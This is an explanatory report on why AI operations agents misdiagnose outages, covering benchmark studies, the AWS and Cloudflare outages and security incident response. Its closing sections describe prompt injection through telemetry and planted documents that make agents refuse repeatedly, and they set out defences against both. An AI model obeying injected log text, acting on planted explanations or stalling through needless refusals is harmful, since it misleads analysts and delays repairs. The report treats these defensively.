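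An agent may also find the decisive clue and discount it. In another problem, someone had changed a database's password, so the service that depended on it kept crashing. A basic network check reached the database but the service could not log in, which fits a wrong password but not a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that changed the password several times as a possible explanation, but still blamed low memory.

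Both faults are common in ordinary engineering work, so the habit of stopping at the first abnormality cannot be a special reaction to unfamiliar incidents. But it probably does more damage in those incidents. In a quiet system with a single application fault, the first abnormality an agent finds is often the fault itself, so an agent that stops early will score well. Noise adds other abnormalities that the agent can mistake for the fault. A hardware fault is worse still, because the first abnormality the agent sees is likely to be one of the fault's effects.

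Clark and colleagues contrast this with a human engineer, who would pursue several hypotheses until the real cause emerged. Good engineers do work this way, but people under pressure also seize on early explanations. The study did not test any engineers, so the comparison is with good practice rather than with measured human performance.

### Evidence missed, misread or set aside

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examines what agents do between their first query and a wrong answer. It draws on 5,000 investigations of 500 incidents in a train-ticket application, carried out by nine agent designs. For each incident, the researchers worked out the path by which the fault had spread from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm, so they could see whether an agent was following that path or leaving it.

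To explain the failures, two of the researchers read all 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai, a general-purpose research agent. The agent made 50 of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 using Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers sorted the mistakes by whether the agent failed to gather evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. The table shows some of the most common mistakes. One investigation could contain several.

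| Mistake | Share of Sonnet 4.6's failures | Share of Qwen3.5-Plus's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compare readings with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not check resources or restarts for a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread what a measurement meant, such as which service was calling which | 86.0% | 61.5% |
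| Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 found the right service in 90.0% of incidents, compared with 79.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus in the same agent. Sonnet also acted on the previous result in 54.3% of its steps, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. When Sonnet failed, it had usually gathered more of the evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the payment incident, a comparable mistake would be to blame checkout for its slow calls.

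The agent ran more rounds of queries when it reached a wrong answer than when it reached a right one. With Qwen, it averaged 50.7 rounds when wrong and 43.1 when right, and the gap was similar with Sonnet. This doesn't prove that extra queries do harm, because harder incidents presumably take longer and the agent presumably gets them wrong more often. It does mean that a long investigation is no sign that the answer is right.

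A list of mistakes compiled from failed investigations may include harmless habits, since successful investigations can be untidy too. Lu and colleagues tested their list by building an add-on to prevent the mistakes on it. The add-on shows the agent what data is available before it begins, asks it to plan how to avoid common oversights, and makes it check its answer against the evidence before submitting. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test suite that they tried. In one incident, a disk fault in a database's storage had slowed down the services that depended on it. The original agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, while the agent with the add-on checked the storage layer and found the fault.

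That is good evidence that at least some of these mistakes cause wrong diagnoses. With the add-on, agents abandoned a source of data after an error or an empty result in 4.7% of investigations, down from 15.1%. But they misread what a measurement meant about as often as before (11.8% without the add-on and 13.6% with it). It may be easier to make an agent look at more evidence than to make it understand what it finds.

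### Considering the right cause and dropping it

Luo and colleagues similarly conclude that Qwen3.7-Plus mostly fails in its final decision, not in its search. They examined runs in which the model had analytical tools and still named the wrong service. In 84% to 95% of those runs, depending on the tools, it had considered the right service along the way.

The definition of "considered" is loose. A service counts if its name appears anywhere in the model's reasoning or in a query, and two of the three applications have only 12 and 15 services, so a model could easily mention most of them in passing. Search can still fail when the system is large and the tools are weak. In the third application, which has 64 services, a model with only basic access to metrics never mentioned the true cause in 30.1% of runs.

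Stronger evidence comes from runs in which a diagnostic tool gave the model a ranked list of suspects. When the model also had tools for analysing anomalies, it abandoned a correct first suggestion in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in only 3.8%. It would have done better by accepting the tool's answer every time. In one incident, the tool correctly ranked a login service first. The model found an unusual memory reading in the payment service and nothing wrong with the login service's memory or processor, so it attributed the slow logins to a problem in the payment service. The fault was a network delay at the login service, which memory and processor readings would not have shown.

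Agents are sometimes right to override such tools. When the model switched from the tool's suggestion to the service with the most anomalous reading, it was right 79% of the time in one application and 5% of the time in the other two. Whether the most anomalous reading points to the cause depends on the system, and an agent new to a system can't easily tell whether it does. Asking for supporting evidence didn't help much either. One of the tools gathers observations that support a given suspect, and the model kept the suspect in 83% of the calls where the suspect was wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest building tools that look for evidence against a suspect instead.

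Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an operations agent, reports that its early agents made many tool calls and had a language model summarise the results, and that the model's performance gradually worsened with each extra batch of telemetry. This is a vendor's account of a design it has since replaced, but it fits the finding that more evidence can lead an agent away from the answer.

One of the two research studies finds that agents often fail to gather the decisive evidence, and the other finds that they have usually considered the right service. Both can be true of the same investigation, because an agent can consider a service without examining it. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that reached the faulty service late in its search but did not read its metrics. It then went back to the service showing the symptom and blamed that one.

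Both studies injected ordinary kinds of fault into demonstration applications and had the agents work from recorded data. They therefore explain how agents fail in general, but they do not show that agents fail differently when a fault is new. SREGym's records contain no evidence of such a difference either.

### Correlation and cause at Anthropic

The same confusion of cause and effect appears in real incidents. Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, described using Claude to investigate its own outages in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in 2026. One kind of outage involves the **KV cache**, a store of intermediate results that lets the servers continue an answer without processing the whole conversation again. If the servers lose this cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many conversations. On the graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear,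 and later both fall together.

The lost cache had caused the extra requests, but each time Claude said that demand had risen and the service needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected this diagnosis six or seven times. He could add a note to Claude's standing instructions so that it got this case right, but he expected it to make the same kind of mistake in situations that no note covered. He also warned that Claude's explanation would easily convince a new team member.

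This is a concept shift, meaning a familiar pattern with an unusual cause. Palcuie and his colleagues knew the fault well. But in most services, rising requests and errors do mean too many customers, and Claude's general knowledge would favour that explanation unless the evidence ruled it out.

Palcuie now tends to ask Claude before he opens his own dashboards. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a burst of server errors, and Claude traced them to a bug in the code that processes images. Palcuie would have filed a bug report and stopped there, but Claude also noticed that every failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created at a steady rate by the same method. Claude concluded that this was fraud.

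Claude handled that incident better, though it was arguably the less familiar of the two. The available evidence may explain the difference. Each query about the accounts could have shown that they had nothing in common, but instead the pattern became more specific. The cache graph showed two lines rising together, which fit both explanations equally well, and Claude picked one without looking for evidence that could distinguish them.

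Timing can also lead to the right answer. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, another engineer at the company describes asking Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Recent changes cause so many problems in software testing that a coincidence in time is a good lead. Engineers at the company that makes the model chose these few cases, so we can't tell from them how often Claude is right. But the cases do show the same kind of reasoning working in one setting and failing in another.

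### Stronger models and vendors' results

Better models may close some of this gap. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the agent with Qwen3.5-Plus found the faulty service in 85.5% of incidents when the service was two steps from the alarm, and in 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Sonnet 4.6, the same agent's success rate fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%.

In SREGym, replacing Kimi K2.5 with Sonnet 4.6 inside STRATUS raised its success rate on the older problems from 27.5% to 63.7% without noise. On the new problems, successful runs rose from four to seven out of 39 without noise and fell from five to four with noise. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the stronger model's large advantage on the older problems did not clearly carry over to the new ones.

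More recent results come from companies that sell agents. Clark and colleagues report that the makers of Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, both released in October 2026, published results on SREGym. Scout is a model specialised for operations work. Buyers need these results broken down by problem group to judge how the agents handle unfamiliar faults, because an agent that solved every older problem and every similar one but failed all 13 new ones would still score 85.6% overall.

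Even a high score on those 13 would become harder to interpret over time, because Clark and colleagues want to turn SREGym into a training environment for operations agents. Once an agent has trained on it, the failing disk is part of the agent's reference set, and testing the agent on unfamiliar faults will require different ones.

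## Failures that involve several systems at once

Some of SREGym's 13 new problems combine a fault in one part of a system with a fault in another, and a full diagnosis has to connect them. A **multi-system failure** is one that can only be explained by faults or interactions in more than one system. These failures can be cascading, concurrent, correlated or metastable, and each type makes a different mistake likely.

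### Cascading, concurrent, correlated and metastable failures

In a **cascading failure**, a fault in one system breaks a second, which may break a third. If an online shop's payment service slows down, checkout runs out of free connections while it waits, and the front page fails because it cannot reach checkout. The usual mistake is to blame a system that failed later in the chain. The front page may have the most errors, but repairing it won't help. One of the nine questions Clark and colleagues use to mark a diagnosis is whether the agent distinguished the origin of the fault from the failures that followed.

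**Concurrent failures** have independent causes but overlap in time. In one SREGym problem, a social network has two faults. A scheduling error keeps a monitoring service from starting, and the service that handles user identities has the wrong network port. Only the wrong port affects users, so an agent should fix it first. An agent that stops at the first abnormality might repair only the monitoring service and report success. An agent that notices both faults might wrongly attribute them to a single cause.

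**Correlated failures** happen together because they share a cause, such as an outage of a login service that all the affected components use or a bad update that they all received. The danger is treating one incident as many, so that each team or agent works on its own service and nobody examines what the services have in common.

Simultaneous failures suggest a shared cause because a given set of services rarely fails together by chance. If three services each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A shared login service with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failing would take down all three a million times as often. But large companies run thousands of services, and with 2,000 services at these odds, an average of two would fail each hour for unrelated reasons. Failing at the same time is therefore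 good evidence of a shared cause only when the services have something in common.

A **metastable failure** continues after the event that triggered it has ended. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, call it a "self-sustaining congestive collapse". For example, a surge of customers slows a service, callers retry, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the surge ends. An engineer who thinks the surge is the whole cause will wait for a recovery that doesn't come. The paper that introduced the term, quoted by Brooker (2021), identifies the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same state.

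*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes that a retry storm can spread to other services, so one incident can be both a metastable failure and a cascade. What recovers after a repair can help identify the kind of failure. Repairing the origin of a simple cascade, or the shared cause of a correlated failure, should restore everything that depended on it. Repairing one of two concurrent faults restores only part of the service, and removing the trigger of a metastable failure may restore nothing.

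### How a retry storm outlasts its trigger

One of SREGym's metastable problems uses a hotel-booking application that receives 3,000 requests a second. When one of its services calls another, it waits only 50 milliseconds before retrying, up to 30 times. SREGym then creates a brief shortage of processor time, so calls time out at about the same moment and the callers all retry together.

If every attempt fails, each request makes one first attempt and 30 retries:

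$$3{,}000 \times (1 + 30) = 93{,}000 \text{ attempts per second}$$

This is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that callers retry immediately and every attempt fails. A request would use up its 31 attempts in about a second and a half, so the load could approach the maximum very quickly.

The overload persists because the servers keep processing attempts that callers have already abandoned and retried. Suppose the servers can handle 4,000 attempts a second, an invented figure that leaves some room above normal demand. They then take 50 milliseconds to clear a queue of 200 attempts. Any attempt that joins a longer queue is answered too late, after the caller has given up and sent another. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, also explains that work on a request past its deadline achieves nothing, and that the retry adds to the overload.

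When the processor shortage ends, the servers can again handle 4,000 attempts a second, but up to 93,000 are arriving. Late answers cause retries, which keep the queue long and further answers late, so the overload continues even without the original shortage.

Isaacs and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, simulated a smaller case. Their server could handle 10 requests a second, and its clients normally sent five. Each client waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. A server with room for 150 requests in its queue was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later, but one with room for 35 recovered. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, and clients wait only five, while a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. Someone looking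 for a fault would probably not suspect the longer queue.

Small differences in the trigger can also determine whether a system recovers. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, sent a replicated database about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries, then cut the main server's processor time by 80%. The database recovered from a nine-second cut, but after a ten-second cut it did not recover during the 500-second experiment, and successful requests fell by about 90%. SREGym's agents took between six and 22 minutes on average to finish a repair, so a failure like this would have become self-sustaining long before an agent finished a repair. Simple automatic limits on retries are better suited to preventing such failures.

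### Which repairs break the loop

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

$C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity. $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the hotel example, $w_L$ is 31. If overload does not reduce the servers' capacity, $w_C$ is 1, and recovery is certain only below 4,000 / 31, or about 129 requests a second. Above that level the application may still recover, depending on the size and duration of the trigger. The table applies this to possible repairs.

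| Repair | Effect in the hotel example | Does it break the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| End the processor shortage | Capacity returns to 4,000 attempts a second, but up to 93,000 arrive | No |
| Turn away customers' requests | Below about 129 requests a second, even 31 attempts each would fit | Yes, but most customers get nothing for a while |
| Allow no more than two retries | At most 9,000 attempts a second arrive | Perhaps; recovery is certain only below about 1,333 requests a second |
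| Stop all retries | 3,000 attempts a second arrive, and the queue shrinks | Yes |
| Add servers | Recovery is certain only with capacity above 93,000 attempts a second | Only with a very large increase |
| Restart the servers | The queue empties | Only if new retries don't refill it |

Changing the order or timing of work can help too. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, 2026) modelled a retry storm and found that it disappeared when callers waited longer after each failed attempt. They prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which can also prevent the failure but doesn't make callers wait longer.

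The most common remedy in practice is to reduce the load by turning customers away. Huang and colleagues studied 21 publicly reported incidents that were, or plausibly were, metastable, and found that engineers reduced the load in more than half of them. The load has to fall further than common sense suggests. In an example by Charapko (2024), a co-author of that study, a system can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750, but once it is stuck, the load has to fall below 500. Even a cut that large may not be enough in a real system. At Twitter, operators cut the load on a struggling service in three rounds, to less than its level before the trouble began, but the service recovered only after they restarted it.

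An agent may have trouble choosing this repair, because demand looks normal once the trigger is gone, yet the right response is to refuse customers the service could usually handle. Refusing them is a write action that does immediate, visible harm, so an owner may reasonably require approval for it. Engineers have trouble with this repair too. Huang and colleagues observe that many begin by fixing the trigger, and that they find it hard to judge how much load to remove if they don't understand the loop.

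### Agents found one half of the problem

Each of SREGym's metastable problems pairs a bad setting in the application with a limit on processor time or memory. The limit leaves the application with too little spare capacity to absorb a disturbance, and the setting turns the disturbance into a lasting overload. Clark and colleagues sometimes call the setting the trigger, but it remains in place after the processor shortage ends, so it is better understood as part of the loop that sustains the overload.

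No agent identified both interacting parts in any of these problems. The agents reliably found the application's bad setting, which appears in request traces and configuration files. They almost never found the resource limit, which produces no errors or failed traces, so an agent has to look for it in the deployment's configuration. In one run, Codex found the limit but blamed it for everything and dismissed the bad setting as a consequence.

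This is narrower than stopping at the first abnormality, because the agents did find a real part of the cause. To go further, an agent would have to ask whether the retry setting was enough to explain the collapse, since the same setting had done no visible harm before the processor shortage. A limit that produces no errors is easy to miss when searching by following errors, and human engineers might miss it too.

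In some runs, the agents still repaired the failure by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the extra traffic. That fits a wider pattern in SREGym, where agents mitigated between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the noise. But Clark and colleagues consider a repair complete only if it also removes the resource limit. Leaving the limit in place gives the application less room to absorb the next surge.

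Other runs went wrong from the start. In a second metastable problem, a setting made every program reclaim memory far too often, and a resource limit left little spare capacity. One agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a profile service that recorded only microseconds of work. It wrongly concluded that someone had added a network delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction. Its reasoning was internally consistent, but pauses to reclaim memory can produce the same gap, and the agent did not test that explanation. It never inspected the memory setting or restarted the programs, so the overload continued.

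### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in its Northern Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours and spread through several systems. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into network addresses. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB's addresses in the region disappeared from DNS.

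The cause was a race between two copies of the same program. One component, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the current one. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

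The table follows the outage from there.

| Time | What happened | What responders knew or could see |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappeared | New connections failed for customers and for AWS's own services |
| 12:38 a.m. | The outage continued | Engineers had identified the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnected some internal services | Important internal tools worked again |
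| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the addresses | DynamoDB was recovering, but EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not launch new ones |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of EC2's management system | Several earlier repairs had not solved the problem |
| 5:28 a.m. | EC2's management system recovered | Some launches succeeded and others exceeded the new limits |
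| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog of network changes caused delays | New servers started without working network connections |
| 6:52 a.m. | Health checks on load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, switched between passing and failing | Monitoring detected the problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off the automatic removal of capacity | Healthy machines returned to service and the extra connection errors stopped |
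| 10:36 a.m. | Network changes reached normal speed | New launches worked normally |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers finished lifting the limits on EC2 | EC2 had fully recovered |

The incident continued after DynamoDB was restored because the outage had left EC2 with a backlog of work. EC2's management system holds a **lease** on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired over more than two and a half hours during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, so customers who didn't need new ones would have noticed little of this.

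When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the system still made no progress after the trigger had gone. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting selected machines to clear their queues.

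Once EC2 could launch servers again, hours of delayed changes then overloaded the software that connects servers to the network. New servers entered service before their connections were ready, so they failed their health checks even though the underlying machines were healthy. The results kept changing, which increased the load on the checking system until it began to remove whole zones' worth of capacity. AWS's engineers had to switch off this automatic removal.

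The error messages could also mislead anyone outside AWS. At 2:25 a.m., EC2 rejected launches with an "insufficient capacity" error. The physical servers existed, but EC2 could not use one without a lease. A responder who saw only the message might reasonably have suspected a shortage of machines. Later, some requests failed with "request limit exceeded" because engineers had imposed limits to help EC2 recover. That responder might reasonably have suspected excessive use by a customer.

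AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the lease collapse, so a responder who relied on runbooks would have found it unfamiliar. But the mechanism, a queue full of work that expires before it can be finished, is well documented in public research. In its account, AWS does not say whether an AI agent took part in the response, so the account is not evidence of whether an agent would have done better or worse than the engineers.

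### Divided access, broken tools and conflicting repairs

SREGym measures only part of what makes these failures hard. The table separates its measurements from evidence about people and ordinary automation.

| Difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Connecting two parts of one failure | Measured: no agent did so in SREGym's metastable problems |
| Evidence and permissions split between teams | SREGym reports no test; each agent can query and change the whole cluster |
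| Tools that depend on the failed system | AWS's human responders faced this; SREGym reports no test with agents |
| Repairs that conflict | Happened between ordinary programs at AWS, and theory explains why; SREGym reports no test with agents |

When a failure spans several systems, the evidence and the authority to fix it can be split between agents. Suppose a retry storm starts between checkout and payments, and each team has its own agent. The payments agent sees requests multiply and may infer that the shop has more customers. The checkout agent sees calls time out and may infer that payments is broken. Only someone who can compare both sides can see that timeouts are causing retries, which cause more timeouts. The payments agent may also be unable to stop the overload, because the retry setting belongs to checkout.

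The boundary can also run between companies. Zhao and colleagues note that when a service runs a customer's code on demand, the decisive evidence may stay inside the provider's systems. In the AWS outage, a customer could not have inspected EC2's leases. An agent in that position can rule out faults in its own company's systems and ask the provider for help, but it won't find the cause by running more queries.

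Within one company, giving an agent read access across teams would remove some of this difficulty, but it would also expose more private data. Access alone would not be enough, because SREGym's agents had the access they needed and still failed to connect the two parts. The way agents search may be at least as much of a problem as their permissions.

**Tools can fail with the service.** AWS's engineers had to repair internal tools before continuing the recovery. The service that issues temporary credentials returned errors until 1:19 a.m., and some customers could not sign in to AWS's management console until 1:25 or open support cases until 2:40. An agent that needed credentials from the affected region to read its logs could have lost access to those logs at the start of the incident, along with its usual way of asking AWS for help.

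Lu and colleagues found that agents often take missing data as a sign of health, so a tool that returns nothing is more dangerous than one that reports an error. During a large outage, an empty log search may mean that the logging system has failed too. Owners can reduce the risk by running the agent outside the region it manages and giving it a second route to the telemetry. The backup also has to take over when the first route returns wrong data. AWS's support site could bypass its account system if that system failed to respond, but during one outage the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

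**Conflicting repairs.** Farahbakhsh and colleagues explain how components that each work well alone can fail together. When one component responds to a disturbance by restoring its own stability, it can disturb another, whose response then disturbs the first. They call a design that permits this cycle a **metastable fault**. Their paper is about ordinary software components, but the same reasoning should apply to agents that each act sensibly on their own measurements. If checkout's agent adds servers to reduce its backlog, payments receives more calls. If payments' agent then restricts incoming calls to protect its servers, checkout's backlog grows, and checkout's agent has a reason to add more servers.

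The race between the Enactors is a real example of automated actions undoing one another. It also shows why checking a service's state before starting a repair may not be enough, because the state can change before the write. The state can also change between an agent proposing a change and a human approving it ten minutes later. The agent should check again immediately before it acts and abandon the change if the evidence no longer supports it.

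Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose two rules for designing safer combinations of components. A component should make potentially disruptive changes only tentatively, and postpone them until stabilizing actions have finished. For a group of operations agents, this could mean that one agent makes reversible changes while the others wait for the service to settle. In a metastable failure, every minute of waiting can add to the backlog, so the agents would also need a rule for which repair goes first.

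A central coordinator could enforce that order, but the agents would then depend on it. AWS ran three independent Enactors so that DynamoDB's addresses would stay up to date if one of them failed. A single coordinator would have to keep working during the outage that the agents are trying to repair, or the agents would need a safe default, such as making no changes, when they cannot reach it.

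## Security incidents and shortages of outside capacity

Very different causes can produce the same message or alarm, as the "insufficient capacity" errors in the AWS outage showed. Somarouthu, whose team runs the servers behind Kiro, says a single dip in availability can come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is in different logs, in a different account, and needs a different query language. An agent that settles on one explanation early may never open the logs that would support another.

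The four causes also need different responses. Suppose an alarm reports that the online shop's payment service is failing one request in ten.

| Cause | Sensible first response | Risk if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| A bad release | Go back to the previous release | In an attack, this may wipe evidence and warn the attacker |
| An attack | Preserve the evidence and find out how far the attacker got | After a bad release, customers wait while engineers hunt for someone who isn't there |
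| A capacity shortage | Shed or move some load, and ask the supplier for more | In an attack that floods the service, the company pays to serve the attacker |
| A badly tuned alarm, such as one that counts mistyped card numbers as failures | Correct the alarm | In any real incident, this silences the warning |

### An outage that looked like an attack

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a file used by its bot-management system doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, so machines across the network crashed. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic.

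Cloudflare's engineers had two reasons to suspect an attack, according to Computer Weekly. The company's public status page went down at about the same time, although it runs outside Cloudflare's own network, and the service seemed to recover briefly before failing again. An attack could explain both signs, but a bad file could not explain the status page failure, which turned out to be a coincidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that tracing the outage to the file took about two and a half hours, including time spent gathering details of an attack that did not exist. Deploying a good copy of the file took another hour.

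These experienced engineers reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence, and an agent with the same evidence might well have made the same mistake. To tell the two causes apart, an agent could check for unusual incoming traffic, which a flood should produce, and for machines that crashed soon after receiving a new file.

The opposite mistake is to treat an attack as a breakdown. This would have been easy in the email service incident where an attacker's use of PowerShell made processes crash. It is often the worse mistake, because the usual repairs for a breakdown can help the attacker.

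### Why an attack needs investigation before repair

Reliability engineers usually repair first and investigate afterwards. If a code change breaks a service, the on-call engineer reverts it and works out later what went wrong. In a book chapter on security incidents, Google reverses this order for a suspected intrusion. A broken system "won't resist being fixed", but an attacker may be watching the responders and working against them. An attacker who notices the response may go quiet, so responders miss some of the ways in, or may destroy as much as possible before leaving.

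According to Google, responders to an attack commonly make the mistake of locking accounts or changing passwords before the investigation is complete, or taking systems offline before they know how far the attack has spread. These steps are reasonable in many outages, so an agent with an excellent record on outages could make the same mistakes in an attack.

Logging in to a compromised server, even just to look around, can expose the responder's credentials to the attacker. Most permission schemes for agents depend on the distinction between safe reads and risky writes, which is therefore less reliable during an intrusion. Google recommends installing evidence-collecting programs on every machine in advance, so that nobody has to log in to a suspect one.

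Restarting a machine clears its memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's program or the only evidence of which passwords the attacker took. A restart is especially tempting because it often works, but an agent with any reason to suspect an intrusion should have someone copy the memory and disk first.

One exception is when vital data or lives are at immediate risk. Google accepts that shutting a system down may then be right, even though the attacker will notice, and says that executives typically make that decision. Another exception is disposable machines. Google describes an organisation that automatically wipes and replaces compromised cloud machines, with little forensic work. Its sales department lets customers try its software on these machines, and the customers often configure them badly. Whether an agent may do the same depends on what data the machine holds and which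 other systems trust it, and an owner can settle both questions before any incident.

An agent's main selling point is its speed, which may help less at the start of an attack than at the start of an outage. Google observes that people reviewing past incidents rarely conclude that starting five minutes sooner would have helped, and that planning usually helps more.

### How far the attacker got

A security investigation can become very large. *How security incidents are different... and how they're exactly the same*, a talk for reliability engineers by de Vesine and Randazzo, describes an invented case of data theft and extortion. The attacker tricks an employee into giving up a login and uses it to explore the company's applications. Blocking that account is necessary but not enough, because the attacker may have created new accounts, altered source code or taken over other users' accounts.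 If the stolen account reached 20 applications, one of which gave access to 50 servers, investigators have 1 + 20 + 50 = 71 sets of data to examine.

Missing logs make this worse, because a company that cannot establish what the attacker took must assume a larger theft, and one that cannot identify the compromised account may have to replace everyone's credentials. Lawyers also need to join the response early, and only people who need the information should receive it. An agent that posts its findings in an open channel, as it would during an outage, could break that rule within minutes.

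Agents have so far had modest results when investigating attacks through logs. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and turned them into 370 cases, with 16.4 million log records and seven arrangements for collecting and keeping logs. Each agent received an unverified lead and had to write a report that cited individual records. For every action by the attacker, the researchers checked whether the available logs contained enough evidence, whether the agent's queries returned it, and whether the report cited it. Agents running on eleven language models found enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, and cited enough for 25.0%. Such a report can show investigators where to look, but a company should not rely on it to declare that the attacker has gone.

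Working out who is responsible for an attack can also take days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

### Telemetry that an attacker can write

An attacker who controls a machine can alter its logs or make it report false measurements. Even an attacker with no access can put text into a company's logs, because services record much of what their users send. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives examples from cloud storage, where users choose the names of the files they request and the text their software uses to identify itself. Accurate logs will include this text, so every program that reads them will receive it.

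If that program is a language model, it may treat the text as an instruction, a problem known as **prompt injection**. The paper identifies three risks for an agent that investigates intrusions. The agent may adopt the attacker's version of events in its report, make tool calls unrelated to the investigation, or pass invented signs of an intrusion to a human analyst. The analyst might well believe them, since the agent's other findings are usually well supported.

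Hostile text can mislead an agent without looking like an order. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that outsiders could mislead operations agents into harmful actions by getting plausible but wrong explanations of errors into the telemetry. The attacker needed no prior knowledge of the target system. The attack exploits agents' tendency to accept the first plausible cause and stop looking, which the agents in SREGym showed without any attacker.

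The same researchers built a defence that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. Most telemetry has a fixed structure and contains little text written by users, so a program can remove that text and leave the rest. In their experiments, this reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at ordinary work. In some incidents, however, the program might remove user text that points to the cause, such as the customer's invalid setting at the email service. An owner could keep the original text where a human can read it but the agent cannot.

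### Controls that the model cannot bypass

Bilal and colleagues describe the danger as a "confused deputy". An attacker doesn't need to break into a restart tool if they can mislead an agent that already has permission to use it. Telling the model to ignore instructions in logs is a weak defence, and the survey calls defences that rely on prompts alone fragile. It recommends controls outside the model, starting with dividing the system into four zones.

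| Zone | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Tickets, chat, log lines that users can influence | Use as leads and confirm them elsewhere |
| Partly trusted records | Runbooks, reports on past incidents | Check who wrote them and whether they are current |
| Privileged tools | Restarts, configuration changes | Give the agent only those it needs |
| Verification | Policy checks, approvals, audit records | Keep beyond the model's control |

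The model may propose a change, but a separate program, the **gate**, decides whether it goes ahead. With words in place of symbols, the survey's rule is:

$$\text{permit} = (\text{policy allows it}) \land (\text{resulting state is safe}) \land (\text{evidence is sound})$$

All three conditions must hold. Restarting the payment service might meet the first two but fail the third if the only reason to restart it is a log line that an outsider could have written.

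To judge whether evidence is sound, the gate can compare different kinds of telemetry. It calculates how far metrics, traces and logs disagree and checks that the result is below a limit:

$$d(\text{metrics},\ \text{traces},\ \text{logs}) \le \delta$$

The owner sets the limit $\delta$ before any attack, using clean data. If the logs indicate that a database has run out of memory, but its memory readings are flat and it responds quickly, the disagreement exceeds the limit, and the agent must find confirmation or lose some of its authority. Bilal and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't prove the telemetry is true. A compromised machine can send false logs and matching false metrics. Ordinary gaps in telemetry will also sometimes trigger the check, so it is more useful for prompting further investigation than for detecting attacks.

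An attacker can also delay the response by planting documents that make a cautious agent refuse repeatedly. The survey therefore proposes a limit on refusals and a simpler, safe fallback mode. It also calls for removing secrets from telemetry before the model receives it, since filtering the model's answers afterwards is too late.

Investigators will later need a record of what the agent did, including at least the evidence it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, the changes it proposed and made, and the checks that allowed them. The record needs protection against tampering, because an attacker could alter it to hide their actions. When networking, security and application teams control different tools, responders also need a list of who may authorise which actions.

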